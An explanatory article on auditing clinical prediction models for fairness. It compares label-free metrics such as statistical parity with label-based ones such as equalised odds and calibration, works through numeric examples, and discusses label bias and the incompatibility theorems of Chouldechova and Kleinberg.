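# Performance-Independent and Performance-Dependent Fairness Metrics in Audits of Clinical Prediction Models

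## Clinical risk models, their labels and the two kinds of fairness metric

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have a particular health outcome within a stated time. For example, FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture in people with weak bones, and QRISK3 estimates the risk of heart disease or stroke. Some models are short equations that a doctor could work through on paper, and others are neural networks that take a whole CT scan as input. The estimates influence who gets a test, an operation or a place in a care programme. A model that works badly for one group of patients, or overlooks that group, can therefore widen existing health inequalities.

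A fairness audit checks for this problem by comparing groups of patients defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, age, ethnicity or deprivation. The auditor can compare how often the model flags patients in each group, which requires no record of who was truly ill, or how well the model's predictions match such a record. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review that catalogued 63 fairness metrics, calls metrics that compare model behaviour, such as flagging, "performance-independent" and those that compare accuracy against the record "performance-dependent". The two kinds can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and the choice between them depends largely on how far the record can be trusted.

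### From a probability to a decision

A clinical prediction model outputs an estimated probability between 0 and 1. A surgeon, however, has to choose one way to operate, so someone must choose a decision threshold, the probability above which the model flags a patient.

The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives) and 164 had a benign one (false positives). Of the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had a benign tumour (true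 negatives) and 20 had a malignant one (false negatives). Every measure of accuracy at a single threshold is calculated from these four counts.

Choosing a threshold also involves a judgement about harm. At a threshold t, the harm of a false positive counts as t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive. For t = 10% this is one ninth, so a surgeon who adopts that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range for ADNEX between 5% (19 unnecessary operations per true positive) and 40% (three for every two). Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should rest on medical reasons of this kind. They object to the common practice of choosing the value that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad.

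The threshold also affects fairness, because changing it rarely changes the number of flagged patients by the same proportion in every group. A model that flags men and women at the same rate with a 10% threshold may flag them at quite different rates with a 20% threshold, so an audit result holds only for the threshold used in the audit.

### Where labels come from

Developers need a label, the recorded outcome for each patient, to train a model and later to evaluate it. They take labels from diagnosis codes in health records or insurance claims, test results, events such as readmission or death, and sometimes spending. None of these is quite the same as the patient's illness, and some match it more closely than others.

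A biopsy result measures disease fairly directly, and Matos and colleagues treat prostate biopsy as a reliable label for the presence and aggressiveness of cancer. But doctors typically refer men for biopsy only after a raised blood test, and a man who never gets the follow-up has no result, so the label may not show unequal access to testing. A diagnosis code is less direct, because it requires that the patient reached a clinician, the clinician made the diagnosis and someone entered the code. Labels based on events can combine more and less reliable measures. The label for the deterioration index sold by the health-records company Epic combines mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care and death. Death is hard to get wrong, but a transfer also depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed.

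Cost is the label furthest from illness. It is a proxy label, which stands in for what the developer wants to know. In *What is Fair?*, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) call the choice of a poor proxy "label bias". Their example is a commercial model in the United States that predicted cost instead of health need, although the health system spent less on Black patients than on similarly healthy White patients.

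*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays, came from the text of radiologists' reports, without a check of each image. Such labels can be systematically wrong. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues compared the "abnormal" labels in a collection of bone and joint X-rays with a radiologist's own review. The labels captured 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. They suggest this is because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. If such errors are more common in one group of patients, they will affect any comparison of accuracy between groups.

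### What an average can hide

Developers usually report a model's performance across all patients together, and a large group dominates that figure. For example, in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested a model that estimates from CT scans whether a lung nodule is malignant. They set the threshold so that the model left 90% of all cancer-free scans unflagged. At that threshold, it flagged 69% of the malignant scans from White participants and 39% of those from Black participants.

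Black participants supplied only 188 of the 5,911 scans and 28 of the 581 malignant ones, so the pooled detection rate, about 67%, is barely below the rate for White participants alone and hides the gap between the groups. The estimate for Black participants is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 59%, but that whole interval lies below the one for White participants (65% to 73%). Differences in the available clinical risk factors did not explain the gap. The AUROC, another common measure of accuracy, would not have revealed the gap either. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.89 for White and 0.82 for Black participants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

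The overlooked group need not be demographic. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who named the problem "hidden stratification", examined a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for cases without one. The model therefore did better on patients whom doctors had already treated, who made up 80% of the cases, than on those still in danger.

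The auditor's choice of groups can therefore decide the result. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a diabetes model tested on 1,285,783 respondents to a US health survey. The AUROC was 0.717 overall, 0.723 for men and 0.712 for women, so an audit by sex alone would have found little difference. But the model was hardly better than chance among elderly respondents, who had the highest absolute risk. Any model that relies on age should lose some performance within an age band, where age varies little, but that doesn't make the model more useful to elderly patients.

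Some models perform similarly across groups. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.683 and 0.694 for its readmission model across five categories of race and ethnicity. The model missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in each category, so similar performance across groups is not evidence that a model serves them well.

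An audit that finds no disparity does not always prove that none exists. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how audits fail, lists three explanations for this result, all with the same printed output: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

### The two kinds of metric and the data each requires

The simplest way to tell the two kinds of metric apart is to list what the auditor has to collect.

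An auditor computes a performance-independent metric from the model's predictions and each patient's group. Some versions also use a legitimate factor, such as illness burden, to compare similar patients. Because the calculation does not use the label, errors in the label cannot distort the result, and the auditor can compute the metric on the day the model goes live, before any outcome has occurred. A performance-dependent metric also requires the label, so the auditor has to wait for the outcomes.

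Other authors make much the same distinction under other names. Feng, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare*, distinguish "equal allocation", which suits models that ration vaccines or transplants, from "equal performance", which suits diagnosis. They also recommend equal allocation where the label has a history of bias. For example, if doctors have referred too few women from one group for a procedure, a model that correctly predicts referrals will understate what those women need. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of the medical literature, calls the two kinds of metric "parity-based" and "performance-based". It found performance-based metrics in 184 papers and parity-based metrics in 84, with 38 papers using both.

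Matos and colleagues consider a performance-dependent metric justified when the label represents patients' health acceptably well. When the label may encode unequal access to care, they consider a performance-independent metric more appropriate, because performance-dependent metrics take the patterns in the recorded data as their baseline and are therefore called "bias-preserving".

The name "performance-independent" can mislead. It describes the data that go into the calculation. It does not mean that the result has nothing to do with accuracy. Within any group, the selection rate, which is the share of patients that the model flags, obeys an exact identity:

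selection rate = true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence here is the share of the group that has the outcome. Every term on the right-hand side requires labels, but the selection rate on the left can be computed by counting flagged patients. If a model becomes worse at detecting disease in one group and nothing else changes, that group's selection rate will fall. The auditor will notice the fall, but cannot tell from the selection rate alone whether the cause is more missed cases, fewer false alarms or less disease. Conversely, a model can have equal selection rates and still be medically worthless, for example if it flags a random fifth of every group.

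### Formulas

In the table below, S is a patient's estimated probability of the outcome, and Y is the label, which equals 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in one group. Each fairness metric compares the same quantity in groups A and B.

| Quantity within one group | Formula | Fairness metric | Condition for parity | Label required? |
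|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (SR) | flagged patients / all patients | Statistical parity | SR in A = SR in B | No |
| Selection rate at level z of a legitimate factor | flagged patients at level z / all patients at level z | Conditional statistical parity | SR in A = SR in B at every level z | No |
| True-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Equal opportunity | TPR in A = TPR in B | Yes |
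| False-positive rate (FPR), or 1 − specificity | FP / (FP + TN) | Predictive equality | FPR in A = FPR in B | Yes |
| TPR and FPR together | as above | Equalised odds | both rates equal in A and B | Yes |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Predictive parity | PPV in A = PPV in B | Yes |
| AUROC | probability that S is higher for a random patient with Y = 1 than for one with Y = 0 | AUROC parity | AUROC in A = AUROC in B | Yes |
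| Calibration | among patients with S = s, the share with Y = 1 is s | Equal calibration | holds for every s in both A and B | Yes |

Metric names in the literature can be misleading, so it is safer to check the formulas. Feng and colleagues, for instance, give "positive predictive value parity" as another name for equal opportunity, but equal opportunity means equal true-positive rates.

The true-positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as their numerator. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, the true-positive rate is retrospective, giving the proportion of patients who turned out to be ill that the model had flagged. The positive predictive value is prospective, giving the proportion of flagged patients who turn out to be ill. At the bedside nobody yet knows the outcome, so the open question is how likely a flagged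 patient is to be ill.

Neither AUROC nor calibration depends on a threshold. AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the estimates would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at very high risk. Calibration would reveal this error. The crudest measure of calibration compares the number of outcomes observed with the number expected, which is the sum of the estimated probabilities. ADNEX had a good AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women, yet they had 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied. A model can underestimate a group's risk in this way even when its AUROC for that group is high. Even so, *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* found that only nine papers took calibration into account.

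AUROC parity also misses errors in how patients from different groups rank against each other, because each group's AUROC compares patients only with others in the same group. A model could rank patients correctly within each sex and still place sick women below healthy men in a shared queue for treatment. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of AUROC that ranks each group against the whole population. Applied to PREVENT, a cardiovascular risk equation, this version revealed differences between groups that the within-group AUROCs had not shown.

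Unlike the measure called net benefit, the quantities in the table do not weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model assesses 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. The outcome is twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| True positives | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
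| False positives | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives | 720 | 810 |
| **Selection rate** | 24% | 17% |
| **True-positive rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 67% | 47% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 88% | 89% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly. It flags the same proportion of sick patients in group A as in group B, and the same is true of healthy patients. It fails statistical parity because it flags 240 people in group A and 170 in group B. It also fails predictive parity because two-thirds of flagged patients in group A have the outcome, compared with less than half in group B.

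Whether any of this is unfair depends partly on what happens to flagged patients. If they are offered a place in a helpful care programme, group A receives 70 more places. If they are given an invasive test, more than half of those tested in group B have it unnecessarily.

The mismatch in predictive value is no accident of the numbers. The definitions give

PPV = (TPR × prevalence) / (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

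so two groups with the same error rates but different prevalence will have different predictive values, unless the model produces no false positives at all (or never detects a true case). Gao and colleagues describe the general form of this conflict. When prevalence differs between groups, statistical parity, equalised odds and parity of predictive values pull against one another, and outside of very special cases a model cannot satisfy any two of them together.

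Equalising the selection rates would break equalised odds, which the model currently satisfies. To match group A's selection rate, the model would have to flag 70 more people in group B. Only 20 patients with the outcome remain unflagged there, so at least 50 of the new flags would fall on people without it. In the best case, group B's true-positive rate would rise to 100% and its false-positive rate to nearly 16%.

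Conditional statistical parity may show a smaller disparity than statistical parity. Suppose that 400 patients in group A and 200 in group B have a high illness burden, and that the model flags 45% of high-burden patients and 10% of the rest in both groups. It would then flag 180 + 60 = 240 patients in group A and 90 + 80 = 170 in group B, matching the totals in the table. The difference in selection rates would come entirely from illness burden, so an auditor who accepts illness burden as a legitimate reason for a flag would find no disparity. However, the measure of illness burden must itself be sound. If it came from past diagnoses, it could reflect the same gaps in access to care as a label would.

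A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups. Suppose the model issues only two estimates, 59% for flagged patients and 4% for everyone else. Both are correct across all 2,000 patients, since 240 of the 410 flagged patients and 60 of the 1,590 others have the outcome, but neither is correct within each group. The 59% estimate is too low for flagged patients in group A, 67% of whom have the outcome, and too high for those in group B, 47% of whom do.

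Overall accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is the least informative row in the table. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients in group B. Its accuracy would be 90%, one percentage point higher than the real model's, but it would miss every case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes the same point about screening for rare conditions.

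Every row below the selection rate depends on the label. Suppose the label is wrong for group B. As in group A, 200 of its patients have the disease, but half of them were never diagnosed, and the model flags those 100 at the same 10% rate as healthy patients. Of the 200 patients with the disease, it then flags 80 who were diagnosed and 10 who were not, a true-positive rate of 45% against 80% in group A. The audit would still show 80% for both groups because it counts the undiagnosed patients as healthy. The selection rates of 24% and 17% would be the only sign in the table that two equally sick groups were getting unequal treatment.

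## What a perfectly accurate model shows about each kind of metric

The model in the last example made its own errors and repeated errors in the label, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose instead that a model always agrees with its label. Any difference in how it treats two groups is then already present in the recorded labels. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) uses this hypothetical model to divide fairness metrics into two classes.

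A metric is bias-preserving if a classifier that reproduces its labels without error always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if such a classifier can fail it. Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group over another, although they later discuss it as harmful. Under this definition, a higher rate of cancer referrals among older patients would count as bias, even if there were a good medical reason for it.

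The test is to replace the model's prediction with the label in the metric's formula and check whether the formula then holds for every dataset. Equal opportunity compares groups by the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. After the replacement, every patient with the outcome is flagged, so the share is 100% in every group and equal opportunity is bias-preserving. Statistical parity compares selection rates, and after the replacement each group's selection rate equals its recorded prevalence. A perfect classifier therefore fails statistical parity whenever recorded prevalence differs between the groups.

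Imperfect models can also pass many metrics. For instance, a model that flags nobody has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. Wachter and colleagues chose the perfect classifier because developers look for the most accurate model that satisfies their chosen metric, and a perfect classifier is the ideal result of that search.

### How 20 metrics divide

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey by Verma and Rubin and classified 13 as bias-preserving. Two of the 13 pass the test only under a condition.

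| Result for a perfect classifier | Metrics | Do they compare predictions with labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes (11) | Predictive parity; equal false-positive rates; equal false-negative rates (equal opportunity); equalised odds; conditional use accuracy equality; overall accuracy equality; treatment equality; calibration; well-calibration; balance for the positive class; balance for the negative class | Yes |
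| Passes if perfect prediction is possible without the sensitive attribute (2) | Causal discrimination; fairness through unawareness | No |
| Can fail (7) | Statistical parity; conditional statistical parity; fairness through awareness; counterfactual fairness; no unresolved discrimination; no proxy discrimination; path-based causal reasoning | No |

The 11 metrics in the top row are all performance-dependent, while statistical parity and its conditional version are performance-independent. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 review, accordingly links "performance-dependent" with "bias-preserving" and "performance-independent" with "bias-transforming" in its glossary. This pairing works well for the metrics that clinical auditors usually compute. Equal opportunity and equalised odds, the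 most popular performance-based metrics in the studies that *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* reviewed, are both bias-preserving. An audit that relies on them alone may therefore miss that doctors under-record an illness in one group.

Still, performance dependence concerns the data used to calculate a metric, while bias preservation concerns the metric's result when predictions equal labels. The two distinctions do not match in several cases.

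Fairness through unawareness requires only that the model does not use the sensitive attribute as an input. Causal discrimination is a similar check that requires the prediction to stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. Neither metric uses labels, but a perfect classifier passes both if its other inputs contain enough information to predict the label. A model could therefore reproduce the under-diagnosis of an ethnic group from postcodes and past appointments without using ethnicity.

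Fairness through awareness concerns individuals and requires similar predictions for similar patients. People must first decide what makes two patients similar. A perfect classifier can fail this requirement if two patients have the same symptoms but only one has a diagnosis, because it will give them different predictions.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly. To check this, an auditor needs a causal model, for example of how ethnicity influences access to a specialist, as well as the predictions and group memberships. Matos and colleagues left causal notions out of their catalogue because such notions require additional steps of this kind.

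A perfect classifier can also fail to equalise net benefit, which is a label-based quantity. Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient minus the number of false positives per patient, with the false positives weighted by their harm. A perfect classifier detects every case and has no false positives, so its net benefit in each group equals the group's prevalence, such as 0.20 in a group with 20% prevalence and 0.12 in a group with 12%. Directly comparing net benefit between groups is therefore performance-dependent but not bias-preserving.

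Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. A perfect classifier makes no errors of either type, so the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Wachter and colleagues nevertheless count the metric as bias-preserving.

Equalised odds is a form of conditional statistical parity, which is the closest link between the two classes. If the auditor picks the label as the legitimate factor, conditional statistical parity requires groups to have equal selection rates among patients with the outcome and among those without it, which is the definition of equalised odds. Much of Wachter and colleagues' objection follows from this. Auditors who use equalised odds have accepted the recorded label as a legitimate reason to treat groups differently, often without discussing it. Conditional statistical parity requires them to name a factor, and they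 can then expect questions about it.

### Two populations with the same record

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 120 in group B. A model learns to copy the diagnoses perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis | 200 | 120 |
| Patients flagged | 200 | 120 |
| **Selection rate** | 20% | 12% |
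| **True-positive rate against the record** | 100% | 100% |
| **False-positive rate against the record** | 0% | 0% |
| **Positive predictive value against the record** | 100% | 100% |
| **Share of ill patients flagged, if 200 in group B are ill** | 100% | 60% |
| **Share of ill patients flagged, if 120 in group B are ill** | 100% | 100% |

Measured against the record, the model has an AUROC of 1 and perfect calibration in both groups, and equalised odds and predictive parity hold. But it misses 80 (40%) of the 200 ill patients in group B. As in the earlier example, the only sign of this is in the selection rates, where group B's rate is 60% of group A's. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) describes a guideline for American employers under which a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, the gap would warrant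 an explanation.

Suppose instead that only 120 patients in group B are ill, perhaps because its members are younger, and that doctors have diagnosed all of them. The record and the model's flags are the same, so every metric that the auditor can compute has the same value as before. The selection rates still violate statistical parity, but this time the violation is a false alarm, because the model has flagged every ill patient and nobody else. Equalising the selection rates would mean either flagging 80 healthy people in group B or withdrawing the flag from 80 ill people in group A.

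Statistical parity can also fail to reveal a real disparity. If group B had 300 ill patients and doctors had diagnosed 200 of them, a model that copied the record would flag 20% of each group, because the undiagnosed cases would exactly offset group B's higher prevalence. The model would satisfy statistical parity, as well as equalised odds measured against the record, but it would miss a third of the ill patients in group B.

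Even when a gap in selection rates reflects a real problem, equalizing the rates does not ensure that the model finds the patients who are ill. In the earlier case with 200 ill patients in each group, a model that only copies diagnoses cannot distinguish the 80 undiagnosed patients in group B from the 800 healthy people. If a developer added 80 flags at random among these 880 people, about seven would go to undiagnosed patients and 73 to healthy people. The selection rate would be 20% in both groups, but the model would still miss about 36% of the ill patients in group B. A real model might do better, since undiagnosed patients may resemble diagnosed ones and so receive somewhat higher estimates than healthy people.

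### Evidence from outside the record

Neither kind of metric can show whether 120 or 200 patients in group B are ill. To find out, the auditor needs information about the label from another source.

One way is to test some of the patients the model did not flag. If 200 patients in group B are ill, 80 of the group's 880 unflagged patients have the disease, so a reliable blood test in a random sample of 100 of them would find about nine cases. If only 120 are ill, the test would find none. It would find none in group A in either case.

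In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) analyse when a second measure of health can show that true illness differs between groups. They compare patients from different groups who have the same model score and check whether the outcome is equally common among them. Suppose the second measure results from the illness, as a blood marker might, and depends on group membership only through the illness. If that measure differs between groups at the same score, then true illness differs too. Without further assumptions, finding no difference in the measure does not show that true illness is equal, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference. In a sample of 100 patients with ten true cases, a blood test that detected only one case in ten would find about one, and could easily find none.

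The implications are reversed if the second measure is a cause of the outcome, as high blood pressure is of stroke, rather than an effect of it. When group membership affects the outcome only through that measure, equal results on the measure at the same score imply equal results on the outcome, but unequal results don't show whether outcomes differ without more assumptions.

The second measure must also work equally well in both groups, which is not a safe assumption. *KAISEN* cites documented failures in particular groups, including those of pulse oximetry, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin. An auditor who checked one biased label against another with a similar bias could conclude that both were sound.

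Complete records would not remove every problem of this kind. Tal (2023) describes "target specification bias", a mismatch between the variable a model predicts and the one decision-makers care about. For example, doctors often want to know what would happen to a patient without treatment, but the records show what happened to patients who may have received it. A high-risk patient saved by treatment is labelled "survived", and a model can predict that label correctly and still understate the patient's need. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the neglect of this problem to a view of accuracy as mere "label-matching", which underlies nearly all common performance measures. Tal warns that this bias leads to overestimated accuracy, wasted medical resources and decisions that can harm patients.

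### Why equal error rates lead to unequal selection rates

The perfect classifier is an extreme case of a relationship that holds for every model. Take a group of n patients with recorded prevalence p. The model's true positives number TPR × p × n, because p × n patients have the outcome and the model flags a fraction TPR of them. Its false positives number FPR × (1 − p) × n. All flagged patients belong to one of these two sets, so adding them and dividing by n gives the identity stated earlier:

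selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If groups A and B have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

selection rate in A − selection rate in B = (TPR − FPR) × (prevalence in A − prevalence in B)

The gap in selection rates is zero only if the two groups have the same prevalence or if TPR equals FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR is useless because it flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate. In the earlier example, TPR is 80%, FPR is 10% and the prevalences are 20% and 10%, so the formula gives a gap of 0.7 × 10 = 7 percentage points, which matches the selection rates of 24% and 17%. For a perfect classifier, TPR − FPR is 1, so the gap in selection rates equals the gap in recorded prevalence, which is 8 points in the example of under-recorded illness.

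When recorded prevalence differs between groups, a model that keeps its error rates equal across them moves further from statistical parity as it becomes more accurate. A developer who wants both equal error rates and statistical parity must then accept lower accuracy in at least one group.

### Conflicts among label-based metrics

Label-based metrics also conflict with one another. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants with a high-risk score had about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

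Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that, given the data, Northpointe's finding made unequal error rates unavoidable. The proof rearranges the formula for predictive value from the earlier worked example:

FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a recorded reoffence.

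Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, that prevalence is 20% in group A and 12% in group B, and that a model detects 80% of cases in each group with a PPV of two-thirds. In group A, it correctly flags 160 patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. In group B, it correctly flags 96 patients and wrongly flags 48 of the 880 healthy ones, a rate of 5.5%. Flagged patients are equally likely to have the condition in both groups, but healthy patients in group A are almost twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

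Chouldechova also estimated that, to keep the PPV equal while lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, the tool would have had to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPV differ and equalising the error rates may be better, at least in some cases. A developer can do this by setting a different threshold for each group.

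All of this assumes that the record of reoffending is accurate, which Chouldechova names as a key limitation. American police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics available at the time, so some people with no recorded reoffence had probably reoffended. If the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, an audit of error rates can mislead, as it does when doctors miss more illness in one group.

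Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for estimated probabilities, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among patients in a group with an estimate of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** patients with the outcome have the same average estimate in both groups.
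- **Balance for the negative class:** patients without the outcome have the same average estimate in both groups.

A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal prevalence. The reasoning is short. Let y be the average estimate for patients with the outcome and x the average for those without it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average estimate in each group equal to its prevalence p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

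(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

Unless both sides are zero, this equation determines p from x and y, so both groups must have the same prevalence. If prevalence differs, both sides must be zero, so x = 0 and y = 1. The model then estimates 0% for every patient without the outcome and 100% for every patient with it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If a model nearly meets all three conditions, either it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence, so allowing small violations does not remove the conflict. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a doctor's judgement. When prevalence is equal, the simplest way to meet all three conditions is to give every patient the average risk, so a model that meets them is not necessarily useful.

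The conflict also appears in practice. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compared many imaging models and found that models with smaller fairness gaps between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for groups defined by age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. KAISEN, a tool for auditing clinical risk models, therefore measures statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration together, and lets each hospital decide which violations it cannot accept.

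The conflicts in both theorems don't arise for a perfect classifier, because they concern how errors are distributed across groups and a perfect classifier makes none. In Chouldechova's formula, a PPV of 100% makes the false-positive rate zero at any prevalence. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues treat the choice between bias-preserving metrics as an engineering decision about how to balance errors. Better predictions can make that choice easier, but they do not remove the conflict with statistical parity.

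The exemption depends only on agreement with the label. The model that misses 40% of the ill patients in group B qualifies for it.

### Risks of enforcing either kind

Wachter and colleagues see dangers in forcing a model to satisfy either kind of metric, as opposed to only measuring it. If a developer equalises error rates against a record that undercounts illness in one group, the model carries the undercount into future decisions. Equal error rates against a proxy label can also hide a skew in the proxy, as happened with the model that predicted cost instead of health need. Once a model is in use, its error rates may be unknown for patients who never received the follow-up needed to produce a label.

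Their warning about statistical parity uses the example of lending. Suppose a bank must approve loans at the same rate in every group, although past discrimination has left one group with lower salaries. The bank may then lend to people who cannot repay, and more of them may go bankrupt, widening the inequality the rule was meant to reduce. A medical equivalent would be to equalise the rate of invasive tests between two groups that really differ in disease prevalence. The additional tests would expose healthy members of the supposedly disadvantaged group to complications.

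Other researchers doubt that statistical parity suits risk prediction. Foulds and Pan quote Moritz Hardt, a co-inventor of equalised odds, who called any paper that adopts statistical parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues say it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

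Foulds and Pan defend performance-independent metrics for some uses by separating prediction from decision. A prediction should match the label, but a fair decision may depart from even a perfectly predicted label, especially when the label is a convenient stand-in and the decision distributes something scarce. Their example is university admission, where poverty and discrimination can lower the grades that a model learns to predict. In medicine, the argument is stronger for places in a care programme, which can help patients with different levels of need, than for cancer surgery, which harms a patient whose tumour is benign.

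Conditional statistical parity avoids some of these problems because it allows for real differences between groups, but the result depends on which factor the auditor chooses. In the under-recorded illness example, an auditor who treated recorded diagnosis as the legitimate factor would no longer find the 8-point gap. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pick whichever factor makes their system look best, and they recommend publishing the choice along with summary statistics so that others can challenge it.

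They recommend bias-transforming metrics mainly for making decisions about people, because they argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality. They accept both kinds for detecting disparities and advise testing with as many metrics as possible. An auditor who did so here would find equal error rates but selection rates of 20% and 12%, which would be a reason to examine the diagnoses in group B before anyone adjusted the model.

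## Why the best possible model can perform differently across groups

No real clinical model is a perfect classifier, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. The best a model can do is output each patient's true risk given the information it receives. If 100 patients have records that imply a 30% risk, such a model estimates 30% for each, and about 30 have the outcome. Statisticians call this model Bayes-optimal. It still makes errors at any threshold, and its error rates can differ between groups.

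Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data are plentiful and representative. Where real health disparities exist, groups differ in their risk factors, in how common a disease is or in how it presents, so even the optimal model will usually perform better in some groups than in others. A performance gap therefore does not prove that the model is faulty, and a model that performs equally across groups may perform worse for one of them than it could.

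### A calibrated model with unequal error rates

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. In group A, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%. In group B, half have a risk of 40% and half have a risk of 60%. A model predicts these risks exactly and flags every patient whose risk is above a threshold of 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 500 | 500 |
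| True positives | 450 | 300 |
| False negatives | 50 | 200 |
| False positives | 50 | 200 |
| True negatives | 450 | 300 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **True-positive rate** | 90% | 60% |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 90% | 60% |
| **AUROC** | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups and satisfies statistical parity, but it misses four times as many cases in group B. The gap comes from a difference in the spread of the risks, because the available information separates ill from healthy patients well in group A and poorly in group B. The incompatibility theorems do not explain the gap, since they concern groups with different prevalence, and prevalence here is 50% in both.

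No developer could do better for group B with the same inputs, so the only way to equalise the error rates would be to make the model worse for group A, for example by reversing its decision for a randomly chosen three in eight of that group's patients. That would add 150 missed cases and 150 false alarms in group A and help nobody in group B. A new test or better records for group B could help. The gap is worth reporting because it shows where doctors know too little about their patients.

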